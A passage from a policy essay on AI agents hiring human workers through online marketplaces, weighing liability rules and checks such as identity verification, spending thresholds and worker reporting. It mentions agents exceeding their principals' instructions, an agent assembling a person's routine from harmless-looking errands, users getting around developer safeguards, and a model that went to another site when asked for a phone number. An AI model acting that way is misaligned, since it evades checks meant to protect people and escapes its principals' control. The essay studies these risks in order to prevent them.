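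Krook counts the agent as a fourth party in each situation, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds someone clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten and not liable in nine. Including the agent makes the liability gap look wider than it is, because it accounts for five of the nine and no court could punish it. The other four seem to be the three outcomes his table marks as a plain no and one of the three he calls unlikely or very unlikely. Workers can't rely on deliberate ignorance as a defense, since courts may treat it as knowledge.

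The third row should worry workers. When nobody can identify the principal, the worker is the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. The worker may also hold the best evidence. If an agent tells a worker that it has decided to do something other than what its principal asked, that message might be the only proof that the agent exceeded its instructions.

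#### Liability for principals

Krook proposes strict liability for principals when the risk is common knowledge, meaning a court could hold them responsible without proof of intent or carelessness. He compares an agent to a dangerous animal. Under the UK's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does.

If agents were well known for setting up pyramid schemes, as in his invented example, the principal would be liable even without having wanted one. That liability would give principals a reason to set spending limits and read approval requests before agreeing to them.

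Krook concedes that the rule would still depend on what people could foresee. The first principal whose agent does something new would escape liability because nobody knew of the risk, but later principals wouldn't. People would also argue about what "common knowledge" means for someone who has just downloaded an assistant to book holidays. The rule has no effect on an agent without a principal.

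Krook doesn't think having a person review each decision would fill the gap either. An agent may make hundreds of decisions on one job, and people who supervise automated systems tend to start trusting them. He suggests reviewing only critical decisions but finds it hard to say in advance which those are. Hiring is easier than most cases because there is a clear point to ask for review, just before money leaves the account.

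#### Liability for workers

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook also calls for strict liability for workers when the risks are common knowledge. His discussion of workers is milder. He suggests courts may come to expect reasonable care, so a worker who accepted a huge money transfer from an AI agent without asking questions would be negligent.

The milder version is much better than holding workers strictly liable. JURIST describes an AI agent that learns someone's daily routine by asking one worker when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house. Each job looks harmless, so even a careful worker would have little reason to refuse. Strict liability would punish workers for something they couldn't have discovered. It would also discourage them from going to the police, because reporting the job would mean admitting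 to an offence.

A duty to ask questions makes sense for obviously suspicious jobs, such as opening an account for a stranger or passing on money, which are also the jobs that turn people into fronts.

#### Liability for developers

Developers are easier to find than principals, and Krook proposes two ways of holding them responsible. Courts could infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices, as Australian law already allows, so that a developer with poor testing and weak safeguards would count as reckless even if no individual employee was. He also proposes making developers strictly liable for large-scale harm to society, as chemical manufacturers are when they pollute a river.

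Developers could argue that a user who deliberately broke through the safeguards caused the harm, which would be a fair defence if the safeguards were good. They could also show that they followed accepted professional practice, although a court can reject a practice that doesn't make sense. Strict liability removes most of these defences. It would penalise a careful developer for failing to stop users from getting around its safeguards, which nobody yet knows how to do despite many years of research.

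If an AI agent has no owner, the developer of its model may be the only company with money to pay for the harm it does. But investigators would first have to find out which model the agent runs on. If it is an open model that anyone can download and change, the original developer may have had no control over the version that did the harm.

Some researchers propose punishing agents through unique identifiers, but Krook notes that a user can start a new copy with a new identifier. Surprisingly, he says little about the duties of marketplaces. A marketplace sees the job before the worker does, holds the money during the work and can refuse to release it, so it is better placed to prevent harm than anyone else in his table.

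### Options for stricter checks

#### Verify every requester

A marketplace could require an ID and a face check before anyone hires. This would help most against an ownerless agent, which would need a person to pass the checks for it, and it would give investigators a name when a principal orders a crime. It would not stop an agent that exceeds its instructions while using its principal's account.

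Verifying requesters may involve far fewer people than verifying workers. RentAHuman's February postings came from at most 232 accounts, 28 using software channels and up to 204 using the web page, while the site had 539,000 registered workers. A marketplace with more customers would need many more checks, and some of those customers would leave for a competitor that didn't require them.

That is a good reason for a government to impose the rule on all marketplaces at once. If only the large ones had to comply, the requesters with something to hide would go to the small ones.

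#### Ask for more as spending grows

A marketplace could let small requesters start with an email address, then ask them for identity documents once their spending passes a threshold. Honest people with one errand would notice no change. Mehta and Deshkumar estimated the most that a single posting of each suspicious type could have cost, and their estimates show where such a threshold would fail.

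| Type of task | Most a posting could cost | Caught at $100? | Caught at $200? | Caught at $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as someone else | $1,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creating accounts for others | $1,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating social media | $500 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abusing referral rewards | $250 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gathering or checking information | $150 | Yes | No | No |
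| Helping with one-time login codes | $60 | No | No | No |

These are upper limits, so a threshold would miss many smaller postings of the same types. The job in which a stranger looks for a named person in San Francisco belongs to a group where no posting cost more than $150, so price is a poor guide to harm here. A requester could also stay below the threshold by spreading jobs across several accounts or marketplaces.

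Spending thresholds would therefore work better alongside a rule about the type of job. A marketplace could ask for identification before any job that involves opening accounts, handling login codes, moving money or finding a particular person, whatever it pays.

#### Limit new accounts

The five busiest software accounts on RentAHuman posted 49 of the 99 jobs that came through software channels. If the site had capped each account at five postings over those two weeks, it would have blocked or delayed at least 24 of those jobs without requiring anyone to show a passport.

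However, the busiest accounts weren't necessarily the worst. One was the apparent coding assistant that wanted software and design work. Some suspicious requesters sought dozens or hundreds of workers in a single posting, so a cap on the number of workers a new account can hire would restrict them more than a cap on postings.

A limit on how many people a new account can hire would slow down an agent that had gone wrong and was hiring dozens of people, which identity checks can't do. It would also delay honest businesses somewhat in their first weeks. It wouldn't stop an agent that needed only one photograph, and an agent with money could get around it by buying several accounts or an old one.

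#### Make it easy for workers to report

Workers read the job and speak to the requester, so they may notice what software misses. In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes an online portal where consumers could report on AI products to state attorneys general. It would be separate from existing complaint systems so that it collects precise information about AI, and it would invite positive reports as well as complaints. A marketplace could run something similar and pass serious cases on.

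The median February posting attracted 29 applicants. If each applicant to a harmful job had a 5% chance of recognising and reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 77%. If applicants to harmless jobs wrongly reported them 0.5% of the time, about 14% of harmless postings would also get a report. Requiring two reports before acting would cut the false alarms to about 1% of harmless postings, but it would catch only 43% of the harmful ones. These reporting rates are invented. The marketplace would also have to pay people to read the reports.

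Reporting would help someone about to become a human front without knowing it, and it might reveal that an agent had exceeded its instructions. It wouldn't help in JURIST's example of the three errands, because none of the workers would have anything to report.

Workers will also keep quiet if reporting a job means losing their pay. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that once people have applied for a job, the requester should have to pay or formally reject them before closing it. A marketplace could go further and use the money in escrow to pay anyone who finished an innocent-looking job and then reported it. Mehta and Deshkumar also want warnings on risky types of job, which would cost very little.

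### What people would lose

Stricter checks shut out some people who have done nothing wrong. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up for RentAHuman from Iran, and during registration the site told him, without citing a law, that its jobs weren't available in his country. He argues that companies' compliance software blocks far more than sanctions rules require. His example is a chess website that might refuse an Iranian student as a member although no regulation forbids the student from joining.

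He worries about workers who most need income from abroad. To collect their pay, they already need a bank account that accepts international transfers, in a country that global payment companies are willing to serve. Further checks on workers would add to these obstacles without identifying any requesters, so a marketplace that wants to stop AI agents from hiring has no good reason to start with them.

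Checks on requesters would exclude people too, especially those without a passport or a phone that can take a clear selfie. The marketplace could accept other evidence, such as a video call or a reference from someone it has already verified. But an agent would use the easiest route, so each alternative that helps an honest person might also make it easier for an agent to find a front.

Identity files are also worth stealing. The company that runs Upwork's checks may keep a selfie for up to three years. People can't change their face or date of birth after a leak, as they could a password. A leak could also weaken the checks, because the North Korean schemes relied on the stolen identities of real Americans. A marketplace could reduce the risk by keeping only the result of the check and the name of the company that performed it. Investigators would then have to ask that company for identity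 records, so it would still need to keep some.

### How much crime the checks would stop

Identity checks almost certainly deter some people, but it is hard to say how many. A marketplace can count the accounts it refuses, but it can't count the harmful requesters who passed or tell whether those it refused went elsewhere, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when a website asked for a phone number.

Harmful requesters are probably rare on a large marketplace, so even a fairly accurate check could refuse far more honest people than dangerous agents. Suppose 100,000 people use a site to hire and ten of the accounts belong to dangerous agents. A check that stops eight of the ten but wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else would turn away about 1,000 honest people, or 125 for each agent it stopped. Having staff review every refusal would lower that number but cost money. The check might well be worth it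 if the eight were planning serious violence, but not if they wanted to inflate a social media account's popularity.

The price of getting around a check is easier to measure than the crime the check prevents. Cambridge researchers already track what sellers charge for phone verification in different countries. Someone could also track prices for accounts that have passed a document and face check, and see whether they rise after a marketplace or bank tightens its rules. If the price stayed near the $150 that one requester offered on RentAHuman in February, the stricter rule would be a greater burden on honest users than on people trying to get past it.

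Marketplaces could also introduce a new check in some countries before others and compare how many abusive jobs workers reported. They would have to publish the results, which might embarrass them, so a regulator would probably have to ask them to do this.
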